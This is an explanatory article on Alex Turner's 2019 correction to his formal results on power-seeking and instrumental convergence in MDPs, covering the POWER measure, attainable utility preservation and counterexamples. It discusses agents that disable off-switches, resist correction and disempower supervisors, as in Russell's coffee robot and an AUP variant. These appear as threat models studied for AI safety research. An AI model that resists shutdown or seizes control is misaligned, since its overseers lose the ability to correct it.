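# Alex Turner's "Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence" (2019)

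## Background: attainable utility and Turner's definition of power

*Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence* is a short post that Alex Turner, then a graduate student at Oregon State University, published on the forum LessWrong on 20 December 2019 under the name TurnTrout. It corrects his claim that agents which pursue their goals optimally can be proved to tend to seek power, which he had made there earlier that month in *Seeking Power is Provably Instrumentally Convergent in MDPs*. Two AI safety researchers, Rohin Shah and Vanessa Kosoy, had pointed out that one of his theorems did not support that claim. Turner kept the theorem and his definition of power as the ability to achieve goals in general, which comes from the earlier post and the paper behind it. He gave up the inference that if a state gives an agent more power, most optimal agents will head for it.

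### The argument Turner wanted to make precise

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would, by default, have incentives to acquire computing power and other resources. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized the idea as the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some means raise the chance of achieving so many final goals, in so many situations, that a broad range of intelligent agents would probably pursue them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares, in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, called the existing arguments intuitively compelling but "primarily philosophical", and offered a toy mathematical model instead. Their model assumes that an agent's goals depend on resources, and Turner wanted a result that didn't need this assumption.

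The disagreement became public in September 2019. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador had written an essay for *Scientific American* arguing that people overestimate the danger of an AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. In the comments under LeCun's post about the essay, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell replied with an example. A robot receives reward only for fetching coffee, a human might switch it off, and the robot has a button that disables the human. The optimal plan includes pressing the button, however small the chance of being switched off, even though the robot has no instinct for survival or power. LeCun answered that designers would have to be remarkably foolish to build such a machine without safeguards in its objective. He also argued that instrumental subgoals drive behaviour much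 more weakly than built-in goals, and cited orangutans as intelligent animals that do not dominate. Zador thought that the scenarios in which killing all humans is the best strategy were probably close to "a set of measure 0".

Russell's example is sound, but it concerns one reward function in one environment. Zador was making a claim about how common such cases are, without a calculation to support it. In *2019 Review Rewrite*, a later assessment of his own work, Turner reads Zador's remark as an estimate of the probability that a deadly action is optimal, given one's beliefs about which objectives people will give to machines. Turner thought the whole debate should have been framed this way, and he set out to develop the mathematics for it.

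### Markov decision processes

Turner uses the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of reinforcement learning. An MDP consists of states, actions and the transitions that actions cause, and the next state depends only on the present state and action. In Pac-Man, for example, the state is everything on the game screen. A reward function represents a goal by assigning a number to each state. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count. A reward r that arrives k steps from now contributes γᵏr, so at γ = 1/2 a reward two steps away counts for a quarter of its size. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that maximizes total discounted reward.

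Turner calls an agent with γ near 1 farsighted. The word describes only how heavily the agent weighs later rewards, not how far ahead it can plan, since every agent in this theory finds the optimal policy exactly. Turner had to clear up this confusion for a commenter under the December post.

In Turner's example, an agent at a start state can eat candy, eat a chocolate bar or hug a friend. Each choice leads to a terminal state, which the agent can never leave, so it collects that state's reward at every step from then on. If the reward function gives 0.2 to candy, 0.9 to chocolate and 0.6 to the hug, the optimal policy is to eat the chocolate. Different rewards could make the hug optimal.

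### Attainable utility and its preservation

The optimal value of a state s under a reward function R, written V*(s, γ), is the greatest discounted reward an agent can obtain from s. Turner also calls this attainable utility, meaning how well the agent could do at a goal from its present state if it pursued that goal optimally. An agent has an attainable utility for every goal, including goals it does not have.

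He had developed the idea for a practical problem. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, imagine a factory robot whose designers have written its reward function slightly wrong. They can correct the function once they notice, but by then the robot may have broken expensive equipment. The designers would like the robot to remain able to serve the correct objective, even though nobody has yet managed to write that objective down. The proposed method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), supplies the agent with a set of auxiliary reward functions and charges it for changing its ability to achieve them:

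PENALTY(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Here Qᵢ(s, a) is the attainable utility for auxiliary goal i if the agent takes action a in state s and then acts optimally, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. The agent maximises its main reward minus λ · PENALTY/SCALE. SCALE is the agent's total ability to achieve the auxiliary goals if it does nothing. Dividing by SCALE keeps the penalty from depending on the units of reward, and λ sets how cautious the agent is.

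The penalty applies to changes in ability, rather than to a list of forbidden acts, because damage tends to affect many goals at once. Breaking a vase interferes with every goal that involves vases, and ruining a machine interferes with every goal that needs its products. An agent that preserves its ability to pursue many arbitrary goals will therefore often preserve its ability to pursue the right one.

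The formula takes an absolute value, so it penalises an agent for becoming more able as well as less. Turner and his co-authors included increases with shutdown in mind. A switched-off agent can achieve nothing, so an agent that avoids being switched off raises its attainable utility for nearly every goal compared with doing nothing. A penalty on decreases alone would not discourage this. In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner reports that the full method achieved the best outcome in all five test environments, while a variant that penalised only decreases disabled its off-switch.

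Looking a single step ahead was not enough either. Suppose the agent will be shut down after two steps unless it disables the switch, and the one auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for each step the agent stays on. If the agent does nothing at the first step, it still has time to disable the switch later, so the penalty for disabling it immediately is only 1. If the comparison were with actual shutdown, the penalty would be 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 at the experiments' γ of 0.996. The successful version therefore compared what would follow over several steps.

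These environments were tiny grids with episodes of at most 20 steps, so the results are weak evidence of how the method performs elsewhere. It was still surprising that as few as five auxiliary reward functions were enough, because they were random numbers with no information about crates, vases or people. If abilities to achieve different goals were unrelated, the method would probably need a huge number of random goals before one of them happened to protect the right things.

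### From attainable utility to POWER

Turner said on the podcast AXRP that when he wrote the preservation paper, he had only intuitive explanations for why this worked, such as that dying ends one's ability to do anything and that moving faster helps with most tasks. He wrote the paper on power to find out what about the structure of the world ties these abilities together.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) adopts what philosophers call the dispositional view, on which power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. Attainable utility measures the ability to achieve one goal, so a natural measure of power is the average attainable utility over many goals. To calculate it, one chooses a probability distribution over reward functions, computes the optimal value of a state for each, and takes the mean. Most of the examples use a uniform distribution,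 in which each state's reward is drawn independently and is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1.

The plain average has two defects. It includes the reward of the state where the agent already is, over which the agent has no control. It also grows without limit as γ approaches 1, because an agent that receives a reward of 1 at every step accumulates 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ). The definition of POWER, which Turner writes in capitals to separate it from the everyday notion, removes both:

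POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

E is the average over reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the current state's reward. The remaining rewards begin one step later, and their weights γ, γ², … sum to γ/(1 − γ), so multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ turns the total into an average per step.

In the candy example, let m be the largest of the three available rewards. An optimal agent collects R(start) now and m at every later step, so its optimal value is R(start) + mγ/(1 − γ). Subtracting R(start) and multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ leaves m, whatever the discount rate. The POWER of the start state is therefore the expected value of the largest of three random rewards.

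For n independent rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the chance that all of them fall below x is xⁿ, so the expected maximum is n/(n + 1). This gives 1/2 for one option, 2/3 for two and 3/4 for three. The start state has three options, so its POWER is 3/4. The candy state has POWER 1/2 because the agent can go nowhere else from it. Each further option adds less than the one before. A fourth would raise POWER to 4/5, and it would stay below 1 however many were added.

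POWER depends on when and for how long the agent can use its options, as well as on how many it has. Suppose the start state leads to either candy or a waiting state, and the agent can reach chocolate or the hug only after waiting. An agent with γ near 0 effectively chooses between the rewards of candy and of waiting, so the start state's POWER is about 2/3. When γ is near 1, almost all the reward comes from whichever of the three final destinations the agent chooses, and POWER approaches 3/4.

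Another example has two states, A and B. The agent can stay at A, but from B it must return to A on the next step. When B has the higher reward, the agent can collect it only every other step. Turner and colleagues calculate the POWER of A as (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), which falls from 2/3 at γ = 0 to 7/12 at γ = 1. If the agent could also stay at B, the POWER of A would be 2/3 for every γ.

Turner defines an action as seeking power relative to another action if it leads, on average, to states with higher POWER. The comparison applies one step at a time. In Turner's example, a clown steals millions from organised crime and then burns the money. Stealing the money sought power and burning it gave power up, so there may be no single answer to whether the clown was seeking power overall. The definition also doesn't settle which action most optimal agents prefer, a question the December correction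 addresses.

### Objections and the alternative of empowerment

POWER is an average over reward functions, so it depends on how those functions are distributed. In the discussion after a short talk Turner gave in June 2020, one listener objected that power seemed to appear only under a particular choice of distribution, since one could instead sample odd goals that favour being unable to do things. The objection is partly right, because a dead end has the greatest POWER if the only reward function considered rewards being there. Turner replied that a distribution which treats all states alike is neutral and recovers the ordinary notion of power. Such a distribution is a reasonable default for studying an environment's structure, but a poor description of the goals people actually give to machines.

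Turner himself also pointed out that his definition can overstate a person's power. Someone facing a dozen soldiers about to shoot has little power in the ordinary sense, but some bizarre sequence of movements might incapacitate the soldiers. If so, an optimal policy would use it, and the person's average optimal value would stay high. Turner preferred to fix this by measuring how well a particular learning algorithm, such as one of human ability, would do across many goals in that situation, but he had no clean way to specify which plans such an algorithm could find.

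Information-theoretic empowerment is an earlier formal measure of control. It is the maximum possible mutual information between an agent's actions and what it observes n steps later, or roughly how much the agent's choices can determine its future observations. Turner and colleagues objected that n is arbitrary and takes no account of the discount rate. In one of their examples, a state's empowerment changes depending on whether n is odd or even. In deterministic worlds, empowerment reduces to the logarithm of the number of observations the agent can reach, which doesn't distinguish a state where the agent can stay from one it can only visit briefly. POWER does distinguish them, as the example of A and B shows. The case for preferring POWER to empowerment rests on small constructed examples like these, and nobody can calculate POWER exactly for a realistic environment.

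### The catastrophic convergence conjecture

Turner's interest in the measure came from a broader view of what makes AI dangerous, which he set out in *Reframing Impact*, a sequence of posts he began in 2019. He argued that events matter to people through their effect on attainable utility, and that a catastrophe is an event that destroys someone's ability to get what they want. Suppose a newcomer seizes a settler's land, fortifies it and hires guards. The soil is as fertile as before, but the newcomer's attainable utility for farming has gone up and the settler's has collapsed.

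The catastrophic convergence conjecture, which appears after the power post in the sequence, extends this to AI: "Unaligned goals tend to have catastrophe-inducing optimal policies because of power-seeking incentives." An agent whose goals differ from ours could harm others without wanting to. If more control over the future helps it achieve its goal, and other agents hold some of that control, then taking it from them reduces their attainable utility.

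Turner divides the case for the conjecture into two claims. The first is that humanity's long-term attainable utility remains reasonably high as long as humanity keeps control over the future. The second is that, realistically, an agent has an incentive to take that control away only to gain power for its own goal. He allows for exceptions. A reward function whose only optimal policy is to do nothing is unaligned but harmless, and one that directly rewards hurting people leads to catastrophe without power-seeking.

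The conjecture is about the real world, or at least complicated environments with many agents. Turner's theorems covered a single agent in a finite MDP, and even there he still had to establish when optimal policies lead towards power.

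## The college and trade school example

The correction relies on an example about education that Rohin Shah suggested as a concrete version of the structure that had caused the problem. In Turner's post, two careers, A and B, require college, and trade school leads to a third, C. Someone who has been to trade school can still go on to college.

If every way of rewarding the careers is equally likely, going straight to college is best for two thirds of goals, even though trade school gives you more power. Trade school gives you more power because all three careers are still open to you there, while only two are open at college.

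By the post's definition, instrumental convergence exists when, at some point, more optimal agents take one action than another. *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the power paper under a different title, gives the formal definition. It considers a starting state, a path the agent might have followed from it, and two states the agent could enter next. For each of the two states, the optimality probability is the share of reward functions whose optimal path continues there. If these probabilities differ for any such pair, instrumental convergence exists downstream of the starting state. The definition doesn't refer to power or resources, so any link between them and instrumental convergence has to be proved.

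### Working out the numbers

The post gives the two-thirds figure without a calculation. To reproduce it, suppose the rewards of A, B and C are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, neither school gives any reward, and each career is a terminal state. Let m be the larger of A's and B's rewards, and let c be C's reward.

An agent at college enters the better of A and B on its next step and stays there. The POWER of college is the average of m, which is 2/3 at every discount rate.

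An agent at trade school can enter C on its next step, which is worth c per step after normalising. It can also spend one step at college and then enter the better of A and B, which is worth γm because everything arrives a step later. For a fixed m, the average of the larger of c and γm is (1 + γ²m²)/2. The average of m² is 1/2, so

POWER(trade school, γ) = 1/2 + γ²/4

This approaches 3/4 as γ approaches 1, but it exceeds college's 2/3 only when γ is above about 0.816 (γ² > 2/3). At γ = 1/2, trade school's POWER is about 0.56, because an agent that impatient gets little from careers it can reach only through another school. The claim that trade school gives more power therefore holds only for a fairly farsighted agent. Turner and colleagues have a simpler example of the same trade-off, in which one state offers two final destinations immediately and another offers three after a one-step delay.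 The second has more POWER only when γ is above 2/3.

An agent that starts before either school and goes straight to college collects m at every step from the second onwards. If it instead goes to trade school and then into C, it collects c over the same steps. It can also go to trade school, then college, then A or B, but this yields m only from the third step, so it is always worse than going straight to college. The agent therefore only has to compare m with c. Each of the three careers is equally likely to be the best, and two of them need college, so college is the optimal first step for 2/3 of reward functions, for every γ strictly between 0 and 1.

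The POWER of the starting point is 3γ/4, which also approaches 3/4 as γ approaches 1. A farsighted agent therefore keeps all its initial power if it goes to trade school and loses some if it goes to college. Most optimal agents still choose college, because they already know which career they want and college is the quickest way to reach it.

### What changes if the schools have rewards

The post speaks only of rewarding careers. Turner's general theory assigns a random reward to every state, and this changes the result. Suppose trade school has reward t and college has reward k, both drawn from the same uniform distribution. Some people might now attend trade school for its own sake. For an agent that wants to end in A or B, stopping at trade school on the way is worth it when

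t > (1 − γ)k + γm

As γ approaches 1, the condition becomes t > m. The detour adds one step at trade school and removes one step from the career, however long the career lasts, and a farsighted agent weighs those two steps almost equally.

In this limit, the agent's first move depends on whether A, B, C or trade school has the largest reward. If it is A or B, the agent goes straight to college. If it is C, the agent goes to trade school, which C requires. If it is trade school, the agent goes there first regardless of which career has the highest reward. All four are equally likely to have the largest reward, so the agent is equally likely to start at college or trade school. The POWER values still approach 3/4 and 2/3.

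College therefore gets its two-thirds majority only if the schools themselves carry no reward. If every state has a reward, college and trade school are equally common first choices, so the counterexample is weaker. Both versions refute the general claim, because trade school has strictly more POWER but is not the more common first choice in either.

### Where the agent starts

POWER and optimality probability can diverge because they measure different things. The POWER of trade school is how well an agent could do from there, averaged over all goals, including goals that would never have led it there. Its optimality probability is the share of goals for which going there is the best move from a particular starting point.

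For an agent that starts at trade school, the option of going on to college is valuable. It takes that option when γm is greater than c, which happens for a share 2γ/3 of reward functions, or close to two thirds when the agent is farsighted. An agent that starts before both schools has no use for the option, at least when the schools carry no reward, because it can go to college directly. It goes to trade school only if its goals favour C, so it never continues from there to college.

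An agent should sometimes pick the state with the most POWER. Suppose it can choose where to start in the world but must choose before learning its goal. If γ is above 0.816 and the schools themselves give no reward, it does better on average by starting at trade school. Turner and colleagues describe a similar agent, which receives tasks at random from a known distribution and has as much free time as it needs between them. If every state can be reached from every other, it should spend that time moving to the state with the highest average optimal value. Both agents have yet to learn their goal and lose nothing by going to the chosen state, whereas the person choosing between college and trade school already knows the goal and has to wait longer for the reward because of the journey.

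An unnamed alignment researcher had objected to Turner that instrumental convergence shouldn't depend on the state of the world. Turner traced the objection to the kind of power-seeking described in Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives*, in which an agent seeks out powerful states wherever it starts. He thought this was usually but not literally true, since some powerful states are "just too out-of-the-way". If trade school is optimal for only a minority of goals, it is hard to see how going there could be instrumentally convergent.

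Turner's reply is convincing as a point about the definition. Even the paper's everyday illustration depends on a starting point. Someone who must travel quickly to a random place on Earth will probably first drive to the nearest airport, and which airport is nearest depends on where they live. A larger airport further away may serve more destinations, but it is a poor first stop for a traveller who already has a direct flight.

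Turner wrote that the college example "kills any hope" of a theorem that optimal agents seek out the states with the most resources. That theorem would have been easy to apply, because knowing that a state was rich in resources would be enough to predict that agents would head for it. Without such a theorem, predictions must also account for the agent's starting point and the routes open to it.

### The same problem in the paper

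Turner's paper already included a case like this when it still had its 2019 title. According to the paper, moving to the state with the greatest POWER is not always instrumentally convergent, because optimality probability depends on the initial state, while the POWER of a future state does not. In its example, the state with less POWER is twice as likely as the other to be the optimal next step as γ approaches 1.

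The final version, *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, formalizes the warning as Proposition B.1, in an appendix on how seeking POWER can be a detour. Turner and colleagues give an environment in which one action leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and another to a state with POWER 2/3, in the limit as γ approaches 1. The first action is optimal for 1/3 of reward functions and the second for 2/3.

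These four numbers match those in the college story with unrewarded schools, but here every state has a uniform random reward, which would produce an even split on the college graph. The proposition's numbers require a slightly different graph, in which the agent can stay at the more powerful state forever, as if trade school were itself the third career. Let t be the reward for staying there, and let m again be the higher of the two rewards beyond the other state. A farsighted agent stays at the powerful state if t is greater than m, which has probability 1/3, and otherwise goes directly to the other state. If t is high enough to justify a visit, it is high enough to justify staying, so no reward function makes passing through the powerful state strictly the best plan.

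Turner and colleagues noticed in the earlier version that the two measures agree again if one deletes every path that is never strictly optimal from the starting state. In this environment, that removes the route from the more powerful state to the other. An agent in the more powerful state can then only stay there, so that state's POWER falls from 3/4 to 1/2. The other state's POWER remains 2/3 and now ranks higher, which matches the choices of optimal agents. The same deletion works in the college story with unrewarded schools, where it leaves trade school with only career C. But one must already know which paths optimal agents would take to decide which to delete, so the method is of little use for predicting their behaviour.

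The counterexample might depend on the uniform distribution. Proposition B.4 concerns a broader claim, based on orbits. An orbit contains every version of a reward function, or of a distribution over reward functions, that results from reassigning rewards among the states. The claim is that if an action leads to more POWER for most of the distributions in every orbit, it is also more likely to be optimal for most of them.

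The same environment is a counterexample to this claim. The agent can reach every final destination of the less powerful state from the more powerful one, so the advantage in POWER holds for most distributions in each orbit. But when all states draw their rewards independently from the same distribution, reassigning rewards among states changes nothing, so the orbit has only one member and a claim about most of the orbit must hold for that member. By Proposition B.1, the less powerful choice is optimal twice as often as the more powerful one under uniform rewards.

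### Agents that cannot see the whole map

These results all assume that the agent knows its environment perfectly and computes the best plan. A commenter on Turner's post suggested that a more limited agent might do better by seeking power. Turner agreed that gaining power is a good heuristic for an agent that can only plan a few steps ahead. An agent that can see the two schools but not yet the rewards of the careers is in nearly the same position as one that hasn't learned its goal, so trade school is the sensible choice if γ is high enough.

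Vanessa Kosoy proposed a different reason to value powerful states. Kosoy considered a random directed graph drawn from some reasonable distribution, which was left to be defined, and called a vertex powerful if paths lead from it to most of the others. Kosoy conjectured that such a vertex will very probably stay connected to most of the graph after small changes, because there are so many ways to reroute. If so, gaining power would protect an agent against errors in its model of the world, or changes in circumstances, better than taking a direct path to its objective.

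A small change to the college story shows how strong this consideration can be. Suppose the schools give no reward, the careers A, B and C give 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6 per step, and γ = 0.99. If A is certain to be available, the agent should go straight to college. Now suppose that A might close for good during the agent's first step at school, and that the agent will find out before choosing again. If A closes, an agent at college would have to take B, while one at trade school could still take C. Going to trade school first loses one step of A's reward if A stays open, but gains 0.3 per step forever if A closes. It becomes the better plan once the chance of closure exceeds about 3%.

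The benefit here comes from having a good fallback. Trade school doesn't make career A safer, because every route to A passes through college, and if college closed, the agent would lose A from either starting point. Kosoy's conjecture concerns graphs with many alternative routes, which a graph with a bottleneck like this one lacks. Kosoy offered it in a comment, without a proof, as a possible way to improve the theory.

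## The theorem whose meaning Turner withdrew

The result that Shah and Kosoy questioned is Theorem 48, the last one in the December 2019 paper. It compares groups of paths that an agent can take from one starting state. Turner and colleagues divide the POWER of the starting state among these paths, according to which path is optimal for each reward function, and call each path's part its power contribution. For a group of paths F,

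contribution(F) = P(F) × A(F)

P(F) is the group's optimality probability, and A(F) is the agent's average reward per step across the reward functions whose optimal path belongs to F. In the candy example, each of the three options is optimal for a third of reward functions and gives an average reward of 3/4 when it is. Each therefore contributes 1/4, and the three add up to the start state's POWER of 3/4.

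### What the theorem claims

Let c be the expected maximum of n random rewards, where n is the number of states in the environment, divided by the mean reward. Theorem 48 covers any two groups of paths F and G from the same start, and any K of at least 1:

if contribution(F) > K · c · contribution(G), then P(F) > K · P(G)

For uniform rewards between 0 and 1, c is n/(n + 1) divided by 1/2, which is always below 2. If one group of paths contributes 100 times as much POWER as another, it should be at least 50 times as likely to contain the optimal path.

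The argument takes only a few lines. Rearranging the definition of contribution gives

P(F)/P(G) = [contribution(F)/contribution(G)] × [A(G)/A(F)]

Turner and colleagues take the average reward A to be at least the mean reward and at most the expected maximum. Their reason for the lower bound is that an agent following its optimal path should do no worse than chance. With these bounds, A(G)/A(F) is at least 1/c, and the theorem follows.

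A reader of the December post asked where the factor of 2 came from, and Turner answered with an analogy about taxes. Everyone in a city pays between 50 cents and $1. The western half pays $99 in total and the eastern half pays $1. At least 99 people must live in the west and at most two in the east, so the west has at least 49.5 times as many people. (Turner wrote 44.5, an arithmetic slip.) The people stand for reward functions, and each person's tax stands for the reward an agent obtains. If 99% of a state's POWER comes from a move that avoids dying, that move should be at least 49.5 times as likely to be optimal as all other moves combined.

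The same reader asked what would follow if one move had only 1.1 times as much power as another. Turner replied that the first move might not be more likely than the second, depending on the environment.

Turner and colleagues concluded from results like this that power-seeking "is, in fact, instrumentally convergent", and that an action's chance of being optimal is roughly proportional to the power it gives the agent. They had argued that if this were true, an agent with even a slightly wrong goal would have an incentive to resist correction and eventually to take resources on a large scale. An agent seeking as much power as possible in the real world might also need to disempower its human supervisors.

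### Why the theorem could not support the conclusion

The conclusion requires a measure of power that we can know before we know what optimal agents do. A power contribution isn't such a measure, because it is calculated by multiplying optimality probability by another number. Turner called the relationship "a bit tautological" and explained in a footnote that we can learn nothing from it about a set of paths unless we already know their optimality probability.

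The tax analogy makes this easy to miss. A city treasurer can know how much each district paid without counting its residents, so the totals are evidence about the population. Nobody has a separate record of power contributions, and to calculate a contribution you have to work out which reward functions make each path optimal. By then you can find the probability directly.

The college example shows how misleading the word "power" can be. Suppose again that the schools carry no reward and γ approaches 1. Every optimal agent ends up in the best of the three careers, whose reward averages 3/4. Going straight to college is optimal for two thirds of reward functions, so college contributes 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2, and trade school contributes 1/3 × 3/4 = 1/4. But POWER is higher at trade school (3/4) than at college (2/3). Someone who took Theorem 48 to be about how much power each school gives a student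 would therefore expect most agents to choose trade school. The contributions correctly favour college only because they include the probabilities 2/3 and 1/3.

Shah, commenting on Turner's correction, said he had at first been confused about why the theorem gave only a bound and not an exact correspondence between contribution and probability. It gives only a bound because the average reward A can differ between paths, which changes how much each path contributes without changing how often it is optimal.

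The version of the college example in which every state has a random reward illustrates Shah's point. As γ approaches 1, agents are equally likely to start at either school. They choose college when career A or B has the highest reward among the three careers and trade school. The expected maximum of four uniform rewards is 4/5, so these agents average 0.8. For half of the agents that start at trade school, career C has the highest reward, and they also average 0.8. For the other half, trade school has the highest reward. They then go on to the best career, which has the second highest of the four rewards and averages 0.6. Together, the agents that start at trade school average 0.7. College therefore contributes 0.40 to the overall average and trade school 0.35, although neither is more likely to be optimal.

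### A gap in the proof

The proof of Theorem 48 contains a mistake separate from the circularity, though Turner wrote that he knew of no mistake in any of the proofs. To show that A is at least the mean reward, Turner and colleagues rely on a proposition about the POWER of a state at the start of a corridor. That proposition doesn't limit the average reward of a single path on the occasions when it is optimal. If a path shares states with its rivals, its being optimal can be a sign that the shared states have low rewards.

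Suppose the start leads only to state a. The agent can stay at a or move to b, and from b it can stay or move to c and remain there. Rewards are uniform and γ is close to 0, so almost all the reward comes from the first step at a, whatever the agent does next. Staying at a is optimal when a has a higher reward than b, which is true for half of reward functions. The reward of a then averages 2/3, so the contribution is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. Going to c is optimal when b has a higher reward than a and c has a higher reward than b, which is true for one sixth of reward functions. The reward of a is then the lowest of the three and averages 1/4, so the contribution is 1/6 × 1/4 = 1/24.

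Staying at a thus contributes 8 times as much POWER as going to c. With four states, the theorem's constant is 1.6, so staying should be at least 8/1.6 = 5 times as likely to be optimal as going to c, but it is only 3 times as likely.

The factor of 2 holds for uniform rewards if each first move leads to a separate part of the environment. The best result available after one move is then independent of the results available after the others, so learning that this move is optimal can't lower its expected reward. The average is therefore at least 1/2, and it can't exceed 1. This covers many of the comparisons that interested Turner, such as whether to make a move that ends a game, but the repaired theorem is just as circular as the original.

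### What counting terminal states can establish

Turner thought he could still claim that most sufficiently farsighted agents avoid dying in Pac-Man and delay the end of a Tic-Tac-Toe game. This claim rests on Theorem 46 and Corollary 47, which avoid the circularity because they use a quantity that one can determine from a map of the environment before choosing any reward function.

Theorem 46 applies when every path worth considering ends in a single state where the agent stays forever. Suppose the agent can reach N such final states, and n of them belong to some group. As γ approaches 1, the rewards along the way become negligible, so the agent heads for whichever final state has the highest reward. If all states draw their rewards independently from the same continuous distribution, each final state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the group's optimality probability is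 n/N. Its power contribution is n/N times the expected maximum of N rewards, so contribution and probability are exactly proportional in this case. By Corollary 47, if one group has more than K times as many final states as another, the agent is more than K times as likely to end up in the larger group.

Turner applied this to a late position in Tic-Tac-Toe. The agent plays O, and the environment includes an opponent that replies automatically to each move. After the game ends, the agent receives the final board's reward forever. All but one of the agent's moves end the game, and the remaining move can lead to five other final boards. For a very farsighted agent, the move that continues the game is optimal for 50% of reward functions, and each other move is optimal for 10%.

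Most of these reward functions are unrelated to winning, since they assign a random number to every board. An agent that continues the game may be aiming for a board on which it loses. The advantage of continuing comes entirely from the number of final boards still available, so it depends on every board having the same chance of a high reward.

Pac-Man is harder to fit to the theorem. If every death leads to the same "game over" screen, death is one final state among thousands of possible futures. But an agent that stays alive usually cycles through a series of screens, and Theorem 46 doesn't cover cycles with more than one state. Turner thought it silly to expect the tendency to disappear just because of such cycles. With uniform rewards it doesn't disappear, though it can become much weaker.

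An agent in a loop receives the average of the rewards in that loop. If each screen's reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the average over a long loop will usually be close to 1/2, while the reward of the single "game over" screen can easily be 0.8 or 0.9. With 1,000 separate loops of 100 screens each, the best loop will average about 0.59, so "game over" will be the best outcome for about 41% of reward functions. Counting each loop as equal to a final state would have given about 0.1%. Turner and colleagues later conjectured that, for uniform rewards, a longer loop is always less likely to be best than a shorter one.

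Most farsighted agents would still avoid death in this example. For uniform rewards, the chance that "game over" beats the best loop is 1 minus the best loop's expected average reward. That average is above 1/2 whenever the agent has different loops to choose from, so death is best for fewer than half of reward functions. But the majority may be far from overwhelming, even though there are many loops.

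### The general theorem Turner hoped to find

At the end of 2019, Turner still thought there was "a pretty good chance" of a fully general theorem stating that, from a given starting state, agents tend to seek out states that give them more control over the future. This wording accounts for the objection that the best move depends on where an agent starts. Turner acknowledged that the theorem might not exist, but expected that failing to prove it would mostly affect how boldly he could present the work to other AI researchers. He softened the language of the earlier post and planned to look for a better theorem after the holidays.

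In a review of his own work on 23 December 2020, Turner reported that the answer was no. His counterexample begins at a crossroads, where the agent can go up to a glade, where it must stay forever, or right to an oasis. From the oasis it goes to a rock, where it can choose between some mountains and a house, where it then stays. It can never go back. Only the agent at the oasis still has a choice to make, so the oasis should count as more powerful than the glade under any reasonable definition.

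The rewards in this example are independent, but they are not uniform. The chance that a reward falls below x is x², which makes high rewards more common than low ones and gives a mean of 2/3. Going up is optimal when

R(glade) ≥ (1 − γ)R(oasis) + γ(1 − γ)R(rock) + γ² max{R(mountains), R(house)}

Turner reported that at γ = 0.12 going up has about a 91% chance of being optimal, and wrote that the "vast majority" of agents go up. By his formula, however, going up is optimal for only about 51% of reward functions. If Y is the right-hand side, the glade's reward falls below Y with probability Y², so going up is optimal with probability 1 minus the average of Y². At γ = 0.12, Y has a mean of about 0.669 and a variance of about 0.044, so the average of Y² is about 0.491.

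No other discount rate makes the share a vast majority. It peaks at just over 51% when γ is about 0.21, and falls below half once γ exceeds about 0.43. In an appendix to the sixth version of the paper, Turner and colleagues describe the same example more cautiously, saying that at γ = 0.12, going up is more probable and gives strictly less POWER. That is correct. The POWER of the glade is 2/3, while that of the oasis is 2/3 + 2γ/15, or about 0.683. The counterexample therefore holds, though the majority is slim.

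Going up has a small advantage because of the shape of the reward distribution. A single reward exceeds the mean of 2/3 five times out of nine, because a few very low rewards pull the mean down. An agent that goes right receives a weighted average of several rewards, which is less likely to be far from the mean. For a short-sighted agent, this effect matters slightly more than the choice at the end of the path. If rewards were uniformly distributed, going up would be optimal for only 1/2 − γ²/6 of reward functions, so going right would be optimal more often at every γ between 0 and 1.

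This failure has a different cause from the one in the college example. Trade school is powerful but out of the way, whereas the glade and the oasis are each one step from the crossroads, and no destination lies beyond both of them. Ruling out detours would not have saved the general theorem. Which move is more often optimal can also depend on the distribution of rewards, so a map of the environment isn't enough to settle it. The December 2019 paper already had an example in which two paths were equally likely to be optimal under uniform rewards but not under the quadratic distribution.

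Turner rewrote the original post, replacing "Provably" in its title with "Often", and set out conditions under which seeking power is more likely to be optimal. He also replaced the term "instrumental convergence" with "robust instrumentality" after the AI researcher Andrew Critch asked what was converging, since the definition involves no process that approaches a limit. The new term didn't catch on, and Turner later abandoned it.

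In a reply to another reader, Turner considered a refined notion of power, which measures how much a part of the future offers an agent given where the agent starts. He wrote that even in this sense, having more power doesn't imply being more likely to be optimal, or vice versa. But many features of an environment cause both, and he now saw the task as describing those features mathematically.

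## The later theorems and their bearing on AI

After the correction, Turner and his co-authors stopped trying to show that optimal agents seek power in general and asked under what conditions they tend to. In a 2020 version of the paper, they counted final states, the method that had survived the correction. They applied it to a grid world from a standard AI textbook, in which the agent can stay in any of 11 squares. Each square is the best place to stay for 1/11 of reward functions, so 10/11 of very farsighted agents avoid any given square, such as one that stands for shutdown. If an agent would otherwise end up there, the same 10/11 act to prevent it, however complicated the required action is.

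This result held only as the discount rate γ approached 1 and only for independent rewards. The sixth version of the paper added a result for every discount rate. The final version, published in 2021 at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, dropped the requirement that rewards be independent.

### Orbits

Suppose that going left leads to a cave, while going right gives a choice between a beach and a forest. All three are terminal states. If the rewards are 9, 4 and 1, there are six ways to assign them, which together form an orbit:

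| Cave | Beach | Forest | Best move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 4 | 1 | left |
| 9 | 1 | 4 | left |
| 4 | 9 | 1 | right |
| 1 | 9 | 4 | right |
| 4 | 1 | 9 | right |
| 1 | 4 | 9 | right |

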